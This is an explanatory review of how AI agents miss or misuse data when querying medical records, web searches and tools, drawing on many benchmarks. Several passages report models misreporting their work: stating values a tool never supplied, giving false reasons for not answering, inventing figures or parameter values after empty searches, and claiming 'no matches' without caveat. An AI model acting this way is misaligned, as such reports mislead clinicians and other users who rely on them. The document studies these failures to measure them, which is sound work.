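correctness = (share fully retrieved × accuracy on those) + (share with gaps × accuracy on those)

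Suppose a model retrieves all the records it needs for 70% of the questions. It answers 60% of these correctly, but only 10% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Perfecting only its retrieval would raise this to 0.60, while perfecting only its reading of complete data would raise it to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Better retrieval alone therefore improves results by up to 15 percentage points, and better reading alone by up to 28. Both together improve them by 55 points, 12 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 12 points come from questions where the model lacks a record and would have misread it anyway.

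If the model retrieves everything for only 40% of the questions, perfect retrieval would instead help more than perfect reading. Accuracy would start at 0.30 and rise to 0.60 with perfect retrieval, but only to 0.46 with perfect reading. Researchers studying different systems can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether retrieval or reasoning is the limit.

The results of Lee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much better retrieval and better reading would each help a real agent. On questions that need records, o4-mini with several calls and code had a recall of about 63%, which seems to be the share of questions with complete data, and it answered 43% correctly. If it never answered correctly when records were missing, it was right on 68% of the questions with complete data (0.43 / 0.63). Perfect retrieval would then raise its overall accuracy to 68%, and perfect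 reading, meaning a correct answer whenever the data is complete, would raise it to 63%. If it instead got 10% of the questions with missing records right, perfect retrieval would raise accuracy to 62% and perfect reading to 67%. Under both assumptions, the two improvements would help about equally.

This estimate probably overstates the benefit of retrieving more data. It assumes that questions with missing records would be as easy as the others once those records were retrieved, but o4-mini missed records mostly on questions about Observations and medications, which were also harder for it to answer.

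Retrieving missing records can even lower the score. This happened in an experiment by Cuturrufo and colleagues when a note helped GPT-5.6 Luna find the right hospital visit. On tasks where the chart held no evidence either way and Luna found the visit, it answered correctly 31% of the time without the note and 29% with it. Luna read the records about as well as before, but it lost the answers it had been getting right by accident.

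### Why the correlations disagree

Braitsch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between utilization and accuracy across models. Lu and colleagues also found a high correlation across models, 0.865, between coverage and decision F1, but the correlation was 0.08 across stages of cases.

That correlation is based on seven models and depends a lot on one of them, GPT-5.4, which is far ahead on both measures. Recalculating it from the published scores without GPT-5.4 gives 0.64, which could easily be chance with only six models.

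Even a solid correlation across models wouldn't show that requesting more improves answers. Imagine three models that work through the same cases twice and request more the second time:

| Model | Requests, first run | Correct | Requests, second run | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 40% | 5 | 40% |
| Medium | 5 | 55% | 7 | 55% |
| Strong | 7 | 70% | 9 | 70% |

Across the models, the number of requests correlates perfectly with accuracy, but the extra requests don't make any model more accurate. The strong model knows more medicine, so it diagnoses better and also thinks of more things to ask. Forcing the weak model to make nine requests might not improve its accuracy at all.

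Within a single model, the opposite can happen, because difficult cases can hide the benefit of extra requests. Suppose a model makes four requests on easy cases and gets 80% of them right. On hard cases it makes ten requests and gets 50% right, but would have got only 30% right if it had stopped at four. The extra requests raised accuracy on hard cases by 20 points, yet accuracy is still lower where the model made more requests.

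Something similar may affect the figure of 0.08, because scores in ClinEnv differ so much between stages that the differences can hide a modest effect of coverage. In cases with several stages, GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 at the final stage, which is usually only about diagnoses, and 0.12 at the intermediate stages, which nearly all involve treatment.

A model can also make more requests without getting more information. Across the seven models in ClinEnv, those that took more turns tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.40). Llama 3.1 70B took the most turns and had almost the lowest coverage.

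*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) compares consultations by what the model asked. Accuracy was higher when the questions covered the benchmark's whole target set of facts, and highest when they also followed the order of the standard diagnostic pathway. This remained true when the models had all 59 decision trees from the source textbook, so missing medical knowledge doesn't explain the difference. But a model may cover the target facts more easily when the case is easy to diagnose, so this comparison has the same weakness as the correlations.

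### The same model with complete data

A better test keeps the model and the cases the same and changes only the data. Ravenda and colleagues ran such a test with simulated consultations, and every model scored at least 25 points lower when it had to gather the information itself.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, ran a similar test on 957 cases from published case reports. The model starts with the patient's history and physical examination. In one version it can request tests once, in another it has up to five rounds, and in a third it gets all the test results in the report. These are the shares of correct diagnoses:

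| Model | One round of requests | Up to five rounds | All results provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.8% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 66.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| o3-mini | 65.0% | 67.2% | 83.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 63.7% | 74.7% | 85.1% |

Giving the models complete results, rather than the results of one round of requests, raised each model's accuracy by 18 to 21 points and removed more than half of its errors. The models date from around the start of 2025, so the exact figures are old, but the improvement is hard to explain by anything except the data, since nothing else important changed.

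As in Ravenda and colleagues' study, though, some of the gain probably comes from the real doctors having already chosen the informative tests.

The middle column shows that models can become more accurate when given several rounds, even if they don't retrieve more data. QwQ's accuracy rose by 11 points, although the share of the reported tests it requested hardly changed (40% to 41%). DeepSeek-R1 gained 4 points even though its share fell from 44% to 41%. Qiu and colleagues think the models benefited from analyzing the same results repeatedly. The models also wasted rounds by requesting tests they already had or that the simulated patient had said were unavailable.

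Missing tests also made the models' explanations less reliable. With complete results, 95% of o3-mini's reasoning steps were factually correct, compared with 83% after one round of requests. Three of the other four models showed a similar drop.

Treatment was much harder than diagnosis. In 496 other cases, the models received all the patient's information and the correct diagnosis, but their choice of treatment matched the real one only 20.9% to 30.7% of the time. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that something other than access to data limits treatment decisions. However, this test has the same weakness as ClinEnv, because a different treatment may also be reasonable. The automatic judge was also less reliable for treatments, with 84% of a sample judged correctly, compared with 96% for diagnoses.

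AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, made a more precise comparison with notes from real patients. For each question, they knew which notes the answer came from. They gave the models no notes, only the patient's other notes, all the notes, or only the relevant ones. On 962 questions that often require combining several discharge summaries, an AI judge gave these scores for correctness, out of 100:

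| Model | No notes | Other notes only | All notes | Relevant notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 2.7 | 27.5 | 75.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.7 | 25.6 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 25.2 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 7.9 | 26.6 | 72.6 | 70.7 |

Adding the relevant notes to the others raised the scores by more than 40 points. Retrieval gaps of this kind clearly cause wrong answers, as expected, since a model can't answer a question about a note it doesn't have. The last two columns give a more useful comparison, in which three of the four models scored 4 to 8 points lower with all the notes than with only the relevant ones.

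### The whole record or a selection

If irrelevant notes can lower the score, giving the model the whole record is an imperfect fix for retrieval gaps, even when the record fits in the model's input. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks the passages that best match the question and adds them to the input. These comparisons therefore test how well the search program selects passages, not how well an agent does.

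AlMannaa and colleagues found that retrieving a selection of passages can work almost as well as giving the model only the relevant notes. For patients with more than 8,000 tokens of notes, Qwen2.5 32B scored 74.2 with only the relevant notes, 73.5 with 15 retrieved passages, and 62.5 with all the notes. Retrieving only five passages left gaps, and the score fell to 60.4, slightly lower than with all the notes.

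The best method also depends on the question. AlMannaa and colleagues compared the two approaches on 185 questions about long records:

| Question type | Questions | Selection did better | Whole record did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts, such as a lab value | 93 | 45% | 45% |
| Patient's condition or care instructions | 47 | 62% | 28% |
| Changes over time | 41 | 37% | 54% |
| Missing information | 4 | 75% | 25% |

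The finding about changes over time makes sense, because a selection of passages can leave out intermediate changes. A model asked whether a patient's kidneys are getting worse needs a series of test results, including old ones that don't closely resemble the question.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models the whole record with four ways of selecting from it. Its 1,000 questions were about patients with an average of about 30 hospital admissions. Their histories averaged 35,000 tokens, short enough for most current models to read in full. Across four open-weight models, selecting passages from the relevant admissions, alone or combined with a list of extracted facts, generally gave the most accurate answers. Selecting only the most recent admissions worked worst when the evidence was far back in the history. The Stanford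 app similarly kept only the latest result of each type.

On harder clinical questions, a model can do equally well with the whole patient record or a selection from it. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for many years. Two of four cancer specialists independently answered each question, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements.

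When given the whole record, the model agreed with the specialists on 75.8% of the questions. Agreement was 75.4% when a search program retrieved passages in several rounds and 71.5% with a single search. An agent that planned its own searches and used tools for reports and lab values agreed with the specialists on 79.6%. It scored only 1 point higher than the model with the whole record on simple lookups, but 9.4 points higher on questions that required applying clinical criteria to several documents.

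Better retrieval seems to explain little of the agent's improvement over a model given the whole record. Most of the improvement came from a library of instructions that told the agent how to reason about particular types of question. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6%, less than a point above the model given the whole record. Removing the filters that let it search by date or document type lowered its score by at most 0.4 points.

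The agent's lead was largest for the ten patients with the longest records, where it scored 75.3% and the whole-record version scored 61.8%. However, the whole-record version may not have received every document, because Moll and colleagues added documents from newest to oldest until the context window was full. Some of the difference may therefore be due to missing older documents, and ten patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

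### Intensive care and the RealICU benchmark

The strongest models in these comparisons took part in Shen, Shen and colleagues' *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark based on 94 intensive-care stays. At 930 points in these stays, the model had to list the patient's urgent problems and recommend actions for the next hour. Senior physicians had decided on the right answers after reviewing the entire stay. The researchers varied how much of the record up to that point the model received:

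| What the model receives | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 31% / 15% | 35% / 30% | 23% / 22% |
| Latest 30 minutes | 26% / 26% | 29% / 28% | 13% / 24% |
| Latest 30 minutes and five similar periods | 34% / 31% | 35% / 40% | 21% / 32% |
| Organized memory of the stay | 53% / 53% | 57% / 53% | 36% / 36% |

In each cell, the first figure is the share of the physicians' listed problems that the model found with five attempts, and the second is the share of their recommended actions. Gemini's 53% for actions is probably a copying error, because it is identical to GPT-5.4's figure and Gemini scored no more than 38% in any of the five largest disease groups.

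All three models recommended actions better with data from a few selected periods than with all the data, and Gemini did worse with all the data than with the latest 30 minutes alone. The history did help Gemini when it was condensed. With a running summary of the stay added to the latest 30 minutes, Gemini found 45% of the problems instead of 26%, and 33% of the actions instead of 26%. Shen and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences in these figures mean little.

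RealICU also has a condition called Oracle, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each case with access to the entire stay, including what happened after the moment being judged. Oracle matched the physicians almost perfectly on whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, with an F1 of 0.987. Gemini with the organized memory scored 0.365. Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem is how agents combine evidence over time, not medical knowledge. However, Oracle could see whether the patient got worse an hour later, so its score reflects hindsight that no amount of retrieval could give an agent at the bedside.

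### How irrelevant data mislead a model

Irrelevant records can make the relevant ones harder to pick out. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found fewer correct answers when a larger share of the retrieved records was irrelevant, even when every relevant record had been retrieved. Irrelevant records can also lead to a wrong answer by being mistaken for relevant ones. For example, a model might treat an old lab result from a past illness as evidence of a current problem.

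*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence for the second kind of harm. The researchers edited medical exam questions to include an irrelevant sentence designed to favor a particular wrong option. When they blocked the model's attention to that sentence, so that it could not influence the output, the model returned to its original answer. The rest of the question stayed the same, so the added sentence must have caused the error.

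The models' internal activity often marked the added sentence as the one that fitted the case least, even when the model followed it. Hong and colleagues used this to build a method that finds and blocks such sentences without being told which they are. It raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with a distracting sentence and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions without one. Ordinary chart entries are probably less harmful individually because they aren't designed to mislead, but a real chart has thousands of them.

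*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) reports that poor retrieval can do the same damage by adding irrelevant material to the model's input. Requesting every record to avoid gaps is therefore risky too. In the kidney example, fetching all 400 Observations returns the two creatinine results the model needs and 398 other records that could mislead it.

### How serious the omissions are

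A missing record can change an answer without endangering anyone, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much missing records matter. In several studies, doctors have graded the severity of models' errors, but these studies mostly don't measure missing records.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 real consultation cases and 1,000 variants of them, for which 29 physicians judged whether possible actions would help or harm the patient. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), AI recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of the cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the model failed to recommend an appropriate action. A model could make this mistake even with all the relevant records, so the figure shows that omissions can be dangerous but not that retrieval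 gaps caused them.

*OmitEHR* (2026) examines what AI-written summaries of hospital stays leave out. Two clinicians reviewed ten possible omissions from each of 25 summaries. They agreed that 71 of the 250 were clinically meaningful, and 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one of these. The test was designed to find the most likely omissions, so it doesn't show what share of a typical record goes missing. But it suggests that the Stanford app could have produced its incomplete summaries even if the model had requested every condition.

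Moll and colleagues graded all of their agent's errors, whatever the cause. The agent made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the specialists had disagreed with each other on 13.6%. But the agent's errors were more often clinically significant (33 of 57) than the specialists' disagreements (12 of 64).

Shen and colleagues measured how often a model recommended something that the physicians had marked as dangerous for that patient. They report that, compared with the version that retrieved similar periods, the organized memory helped GPT-5.4 find more of the right actions but also raised the share of dangerous recommendations from 23% to 47%.

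The 47% figure is inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown. In the five largest disease groups, which include 82% of the patients, the rate of dangerous recommendations with the organized memory was between 10% and 18%. Even if every recommendation for the other patients had been dangerous, the average would be only about 30%. On a larger set of 11,862 points labeled by Oracle, GPT-5.4's rate was 9% with the memory and 10% with retrieved periods. Qwen3's rose from 23% to 29% on the same set, so some models may face a trade-off, but probably a much smaller one than the 47% figure suggests.

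None of these studies measures the harm done when a model fails to retrieve a record. Researchers could measure it by running the same cases with and without a particular record and asking clinicians to grade the answers that change. The harm would probably vary widely between records, since missing a severe drug allergy can be fatal, while missing one of many normal blood tests usually makes no difference.

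## Is incomplete retrieval specific to medical records?

Models also miss data they need when they search the web or use ordinary software tools, so the failure isn't specific to medicine. A model can have most of the abilities needed to use tools well and still miss data.

Suppose someone asks a model for yesterday's closing prices of five shares. The model has to recognize that it needs a tool, choose the price tool over a news search, and fill in the tool's parameters (a share's symbol and a date). It also has to make all five calls. If it has a 95% chance of making each call, independently of the others, it makes all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten calls, the figure is 60%.

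### General function-calling tests

The best-known general test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls it a widely used reference point for how well models choose functions and fill in their parameters.

BFCL's task types roughly match the four abilities, and *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) lists several of them. In "irrelevance" tasks, no available function fits the request, so the model should make no call. In "multiple" tasks, it has to pick the right function from several. "Simple" tasks offer one function, so the parameters matter most. "Parallel" tasks require several calls at once, and "parallel multiple" tasks add a choice of functions. The third version of the leaderboard added longer conversations, including some that lack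 a function the model needs.

The software scores a call by splitting it into the function's name, parameters and values, and comparing these with accepted answers. The order of the parameters doesn't matter, but the data types must be right. *TinyLLM* (2025) notes that BFCL also reports whether calls can run.

BFCL does penalize omissions, because one missing call fails a parallel task. But the request usually names everything the model has to look up, as with the five shares. A doctor who asks whether a patient's medicines are safe for the kidneys doesn't mention creatinine, so the model has to work out that it needs those results. A model could therefore do very well on parallel tasks and still request too few records from a medical chart.

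Comparing the structure of calls also can't show whether they would find anything. *MAVEN* (2026) makes the related objection that the method may not capture whether a call is right in real use. The respiratory-rate query in FHIR-AgentBench found nothing, but it would probably pass such a comparison because it had a valid form and used the standard code.

### Errors in the parameters

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified five types of error that models make when filling in parameters, using logs from ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use web tools. The model may leave out a parameter, add one the user never mentioned, invent a parameter name the tool doesn't have, give a value that departs from the task (such as the wrong region), or give a value that breaks the tool's format rules.

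An invented name stops the tool from working, which makes the problem visible. Some of the other errors can cause a retrieval gap without any error message. For example, if a model adds an unrequested limit on the number of results, the tool runs normally but returns only some of the records.

Xiong and colleagues then took 600 runs for each of four models and changed the inputs in 15 ways. They counted how often the new calls departed from the original correct ones. These are the rates of values that departed from the task after three of the changes:

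| Change to the input | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detail removed from the user's request | 58% | 51% | 42% | 55% |
| Wrong data types in the tool's description | 46% | 49% | 14% | 38% |
| Fields in the tool's output renamed in another style | 19% | 20% | 7% | 1% |

The first row partly reflects an impossible task, because a model can't know a detail that the user left out. The model could look the detail up or ask for it, and Xiong and colleagues saw models call another tool to find missing information. But the models often made up a value and went ahead.

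When the researchers deleted the descriptions of required parameters, the models left out parameters in 5% to 22% of runs. The rate of invented names stayed below 4% whatever the change. Good descriptions therefore seem to prevent many errors, which fits the view that the interface matters.

The last row of the table is odd, since changing a field's name from something like `patient_id` to `patientId` should hardly matter. Most of the other minor changes also gave rates near 20% for the two GPT models. There was no rerun with unchanged inputs, so much of that 20% may be ordinary variation between runs. The models are old, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

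### Tests that require a complete list

Some web-search tests come closer to the problem with medical records, because the model has to find every item without knowing how many there are. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, many of which have a list as their answer. One question is which countries had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85% in 2023. An answer is fully correct only if it includes every item on the reference list and nothing else.

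The best system in their paper, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave fully correct answers to 66% of the questions. Its F1, which gives partial credit, was 82%. About 14% of its answers had only some of the right items, 10% had all of them plus wrong ones, and 10% had none. Incomplete lists therefore made up about 40% of its failures. Gupta and colleagues blame some of the incomplete lists on the agent stopping too soon, but they scored only the final answers, so an item could also be missing because the agent misread a page.

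In one failure, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data it needed, but its tool couldn't open the file, and the model stopped there. The Gemini agent had the same difficulty with the same data but went on to other sources and gave a partly correct answer.

Newer models do better. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA*, a set of test runs by a company that sells access to many models, reports that 77.0% of Claude Opus 5's answers were complete in August 2026. That model read only excerpts from search results, so it might do better with full pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's score of 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5, but doesn't specify whether this is F1 or the share of complete answers, two measures that were 16 points apart for the Gemini agent.

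OpenRouter also published an example from outside medicine of a model requesting too little information. The model had to name the universities that met all three criteria: the top 20 of a world ranking, the top 10 of its US ranking and the top 10 for arts and humanities. It never ran a separate search for the US ranking, and it named two of the five universities that qualified.

### Complete tables

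Tables are much harder to complete than lists. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks in English and Chinese that each require a whole table, such as every launch of a rocket family with its date and outcome. In OpenRouter's *WideSearch* runs from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 84.0% for single items but completed only 21 of 100 tables. GPT-5.6 Luna had an F1 of 83.4% and completed 22%. Both did much better than OpenAI's o3 in the original paper, which completed about 4.5% when working alone. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) made the tasks harder by also requiring a chain of reasoning, and agents succeeded on 2.39% of them on average.

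The score for single items can understate how much of an answer is missing. One task was to list certain clinics around Fresno, California, with each one's name, county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The right answer had six clinics, or 30 cells. The model found three clinics and filled in 15 cells, 14 correctly. Its precision was 14/15 and its recall 14/30, which gives an F1 of 62%.

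Jeong (2026), in *Ko-WideSearch*, separates missing rows from wrong cells. The benchmark has 228 tables on Korean subjects, such as the low-cost airlines that fly in the country and the size of each one's fleet. The first three columns below are F1 scores, and the last is the share of tables with no errors:

| Model | Rows found | Cells right, in rows found | Whole rows right | Whole tables right |
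|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 75.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4% | 63.9% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.3% | 55.9% | 33.3% | 5.7% |

The best models found nearly all the rows. Claude Opus 4.7 had a substantially wrong set of rows in only 18% of tasks, but wrong cells made its answer incorrect in another 66%. Differences in wording explain little of this, because a more lenient scorer raised whole-row scores by at most 5 points.

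A cell may be wrong because the model misread a page or because it never opened the page it needed. For example, the list of airlines may be on one page and the size of each fleet on another. Jeong's scores don't separate these causes, but they suggest that finding the pages matters. GPT-5.5 scored 75% on whole rows when a single page held the entire table and 51% when the data were on several pages. This comparison isn't quite fair, because all the single-page tables are in the easiest group. But within that group, Jeong's averages imply a score of about 54% for tables that needed several pages, which is still 21 points lower than for single-page tables.

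### More searching by the same model

Jeong concludes that more searching doesn't make tables more complete. Qwen3.6 35B made 66 tool calls per table and had nearly the lowest score, while GPT-5.5 made 33 and scored highest on whole rows. But this compares different models, and a weak model may search a lot because it's struggling. The correlations in the medical studies have the same weakness.

OpenRouter ran the same models on DeepSearchQA with different limits on searching, which is a better test. The table gives the share of complete answers, with the search engine in brackets:

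| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Parallel) | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Parallel) | 42.7% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Perplexity) | 38.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Parallel) | 22.0% | 51.5% | 64.0% |

Each model completed far more lists when it could search for longer. Some runs covered only 100 questions, but the gains are too large and consistent to be chance. Although raising the step limit made little difference in KlinikeBench, the lowest limit there was already 32 steps. A tight step limit causes some gaps, but others have different causes and remain even when the limit is generous.

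Table completion improved less with more turns. Using the Perplexity search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 13% of the WideSearch tables with one turn, 18% with five and 21% with 25.

### Repeated runs

A model that finds everything once may miss something the next time, as the Stanford doctors noticed when they asked their app identical questions. Researchers often report the average or the best of several runs, which doesn't show how often all the runs succeed. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), for example, gives the average and the best result over four runs on WideSearch.

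Gupta and colleagues report that the share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. They don't explain how they combined the attempts. If a question counted as solved when any attempt was right, both of two attempts were right on about 60% of questions (2 × 67.2 − 74.5). If the attempts were independent, both would be right only 45% of the time, so the agent must have answered some questions reliably and failed others repeatedly.

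GPT-5.5 shows a similar pattern on PhysicianBench. It completed 28% of the tasks in all three attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each succeeding at its single-attempt rate of 46.3%, that figure would have been 10%.

Knorr and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models five times on each of 424 questions from FHIR-AgentBench. They published the average score and the share of questions that a model got right at least once. If a model got a question right sometimes but not always, it must have had between one and four right answers, which limits how many questions it can have got right all five times:

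| Model | Average | Right at least once | Right all five times (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11.1% | 29.5% | 0–7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.7% | 47.2% | 0–13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.5% | 53.8% | 0–27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3% | 68.6% | 0–32% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the benchmark | 76.7% | 79.7% | 65–76% |

Before training, the 8B model's average varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, but its answers to at least a third of the questions switched between right and wrong, even though Knorr and colleagues had set the temperature low to limit randomness. Jeong also found stable averages when three models repeated 30 of the table tasks. A steady benchmark score therefore doesn't mean a user would get the same answer twice.

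These figures measure correct answers, so both reasoning errors and missed records lower them. They also show that the 77% in the five-share example depends on assuming that the model misses each call independently. If a model makes each of five calls 95% of the time on average, it could make all five from 75% of the time, if it never misses more than one at once, to 95%, if it misses all five whenever it misses any.

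### What makes health records harder

Web searches and medical charts present some of the same difficulties, but three features of charts make gaps more likely or harder to see.

The first is local coding. Hospitals use different codes for the same clinical fact and, as Knorr and colleagues point out, different resource types and fields. A web search engine can usually handle a synonym, but a FHIR filter for one code can't. A faulty FHIR query may also return an empty list, whereas many of the tools that Xiong and colleagues studied fail outright if a required parameter is missing.

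Links between records are another difficulty. Jeong's tables show a similar problem on the web, but a web page often repeats the important facts from the pages it links to, whereas a prescription may give the drug's name only in a linked record.

Finally, a chart rarely shows how much is missing. In one of Jeong's tasks, the table covers 17 Korean provinces in two elections, so a model can work out that it needs 34 rows. The models found the rows about as well in the hardest group of tables as in the easiest, which Jeong attributes to the regular structure of sports seasons. A patient, by contrast, may have two creatinine results or two hundred. A FHIR server can report how many records match a query, but this number doesn't include records the query was too narrow to match.

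In other ways, charts are easier to search than the web. All the records belong to one patient, and with the right tool a single call can return every record of a given type. But agents can still miss evidence in a limited collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gave agents a fixed set of documents instead of the live web, and they had trouble consistently finding all the evidence they needed even with some of the best search programs available.

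## Do models notice when data are missing?

If a model notices that a record is missing, it can search again or warn the user. But the tool's output often gives no sign of a gap, and models that notice one don't always act on it.

### Why a gap can be silent

An agent in FHIR-AgentBench searched for a patient's respiratory rates under a code the hospital didn't use and got an empty list, which is also what it would have got if nobody had measured them.

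*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial databases. One database of people and their employers used the term "vp" for vice presidents. A search with that term returned 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the server reported success both times.

The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks with these databases. For one filter, the tool's description gave only one example of an accepted term, and in all 88 attempts the models chose a term that didn't work. After the researchers put the full list of terms in the tool's formal definition, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts.

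The researchers also followed 94 tasks in which the search came back empty. The models tried another term in only 11 of them and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 tasks, the models told the user that there were no matches, and in 28% they did so without any caveat. In 12%, they made up a figure. Most answers included some hedge. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases, but they published the record of every call.

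A bad filter can also return too many records. In the same database, a company-size range in the wrong format returned as many results as a search with no range, because the server had ignored it. HL7 requires programs to check for this in FHIR, using a link in the results that shows which filters the server applied. A program can also ask the server to reject filters it doesn't recognize, but HL7 doesn't require servers to comply. Rejecting unrecognized filters also wouldn't catch a wrong code, since the filter itself is valid.

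Models handle failures much better when the tool reports them. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as a patient's latest hemoglobin, and made the tool fail every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for not answering. No answers were dishonest under their standard prompt when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45% of answers were dishonest. When it returned an empty result, 8% were.

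That is far below the 41% in Li and colleagues' study, and differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. A hemoglobin level can't be "none", so an empty result doesn't answer the question, whereas zero is a believable answer to how many people hold a certain job. If so, the riskiest questions about a patient's chart are those where "none" is plausible, such as whether the patient has any allergies.

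### Three ways to report an empty search

After an empty search for allergies, a model could reply "the record shows none", "I found none" or "I have not looked everywhere".

"The record shows none" is justified if the chart states that the patient has no known allergies, or if the model has searched every place where an allergy could be recorded. "I found none" is true even after a very poor search, so the user can't tell how much to rely on it. "I have not looked everywhere" is more useful if the model says what it skipped, for instance that it checked the allergy list but not the clinical notes.

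Few benchmarks distinguish answers an agent has checked from answers it hasn't. *GroundEval* (2026) does so for workplace records. An agent asked whether anyone wrote a report after an incident gets credit for a correct "no" only if it searched the places where the report would be. *AgentAbstain* (2026) accepts an answer after a tool failure if the agent labels the parts it couldn't verify, but not if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

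### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a model has enough information to answer a question. The context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so in principle a system could apply it while running.

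Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 hand-labeled cases. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort the questions in three general-knowledge datasets by whether their context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, but they were still right on 35% to 62% of these questions. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options or filled in one missing fact.

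Models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without the text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the text makes more questions answerable. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text also makes models more confident.

The test is harder to apply to medical records. Incomplete information counts as insufficient under the definition, but a judge may not be able to tell that it is incomplete. For the question about ostomy output, an agent fetched Procedures and answered 0. A judge who saw only those Procedures could easily find that answer plausible, because nothing in them shows that the hospital recorded the output elsewhere. For counts, latest values and claims of absence, the judge also needs to know where the model searched.

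Later studies judge sufficiency in other ways. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark with five levels of evidence instead of two. Models tested on it answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) counts evidence as sufficient only if it contains a complete set that human annotators marked. This test would catch the ostomy error, but it requires an answer key. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) has a model repeatedly suggest what information might be missing and then check the text for it. A system could do this without an answer key.

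### When the answer has been removed

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions with answers in Wikipedia and deleted the passages containing those answers from the search index. The search tool still returned passages, but none had the answer. In one variation, the tool instead returned a message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information. In another, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to answer "unknown" if it had no evidence.

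These are averages over the two sets of questions:

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory | Abstained, tool reports a miss | Abstained, prompt instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 62% | 5% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 50% | 12% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 41% | 32% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 51% | 41% | 4% | 21% |

The first three columns don't add up to 100%, apparently because some runs ended without an answer. The wrong answers include hedged ones, and the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong, so the true error rates are lower.

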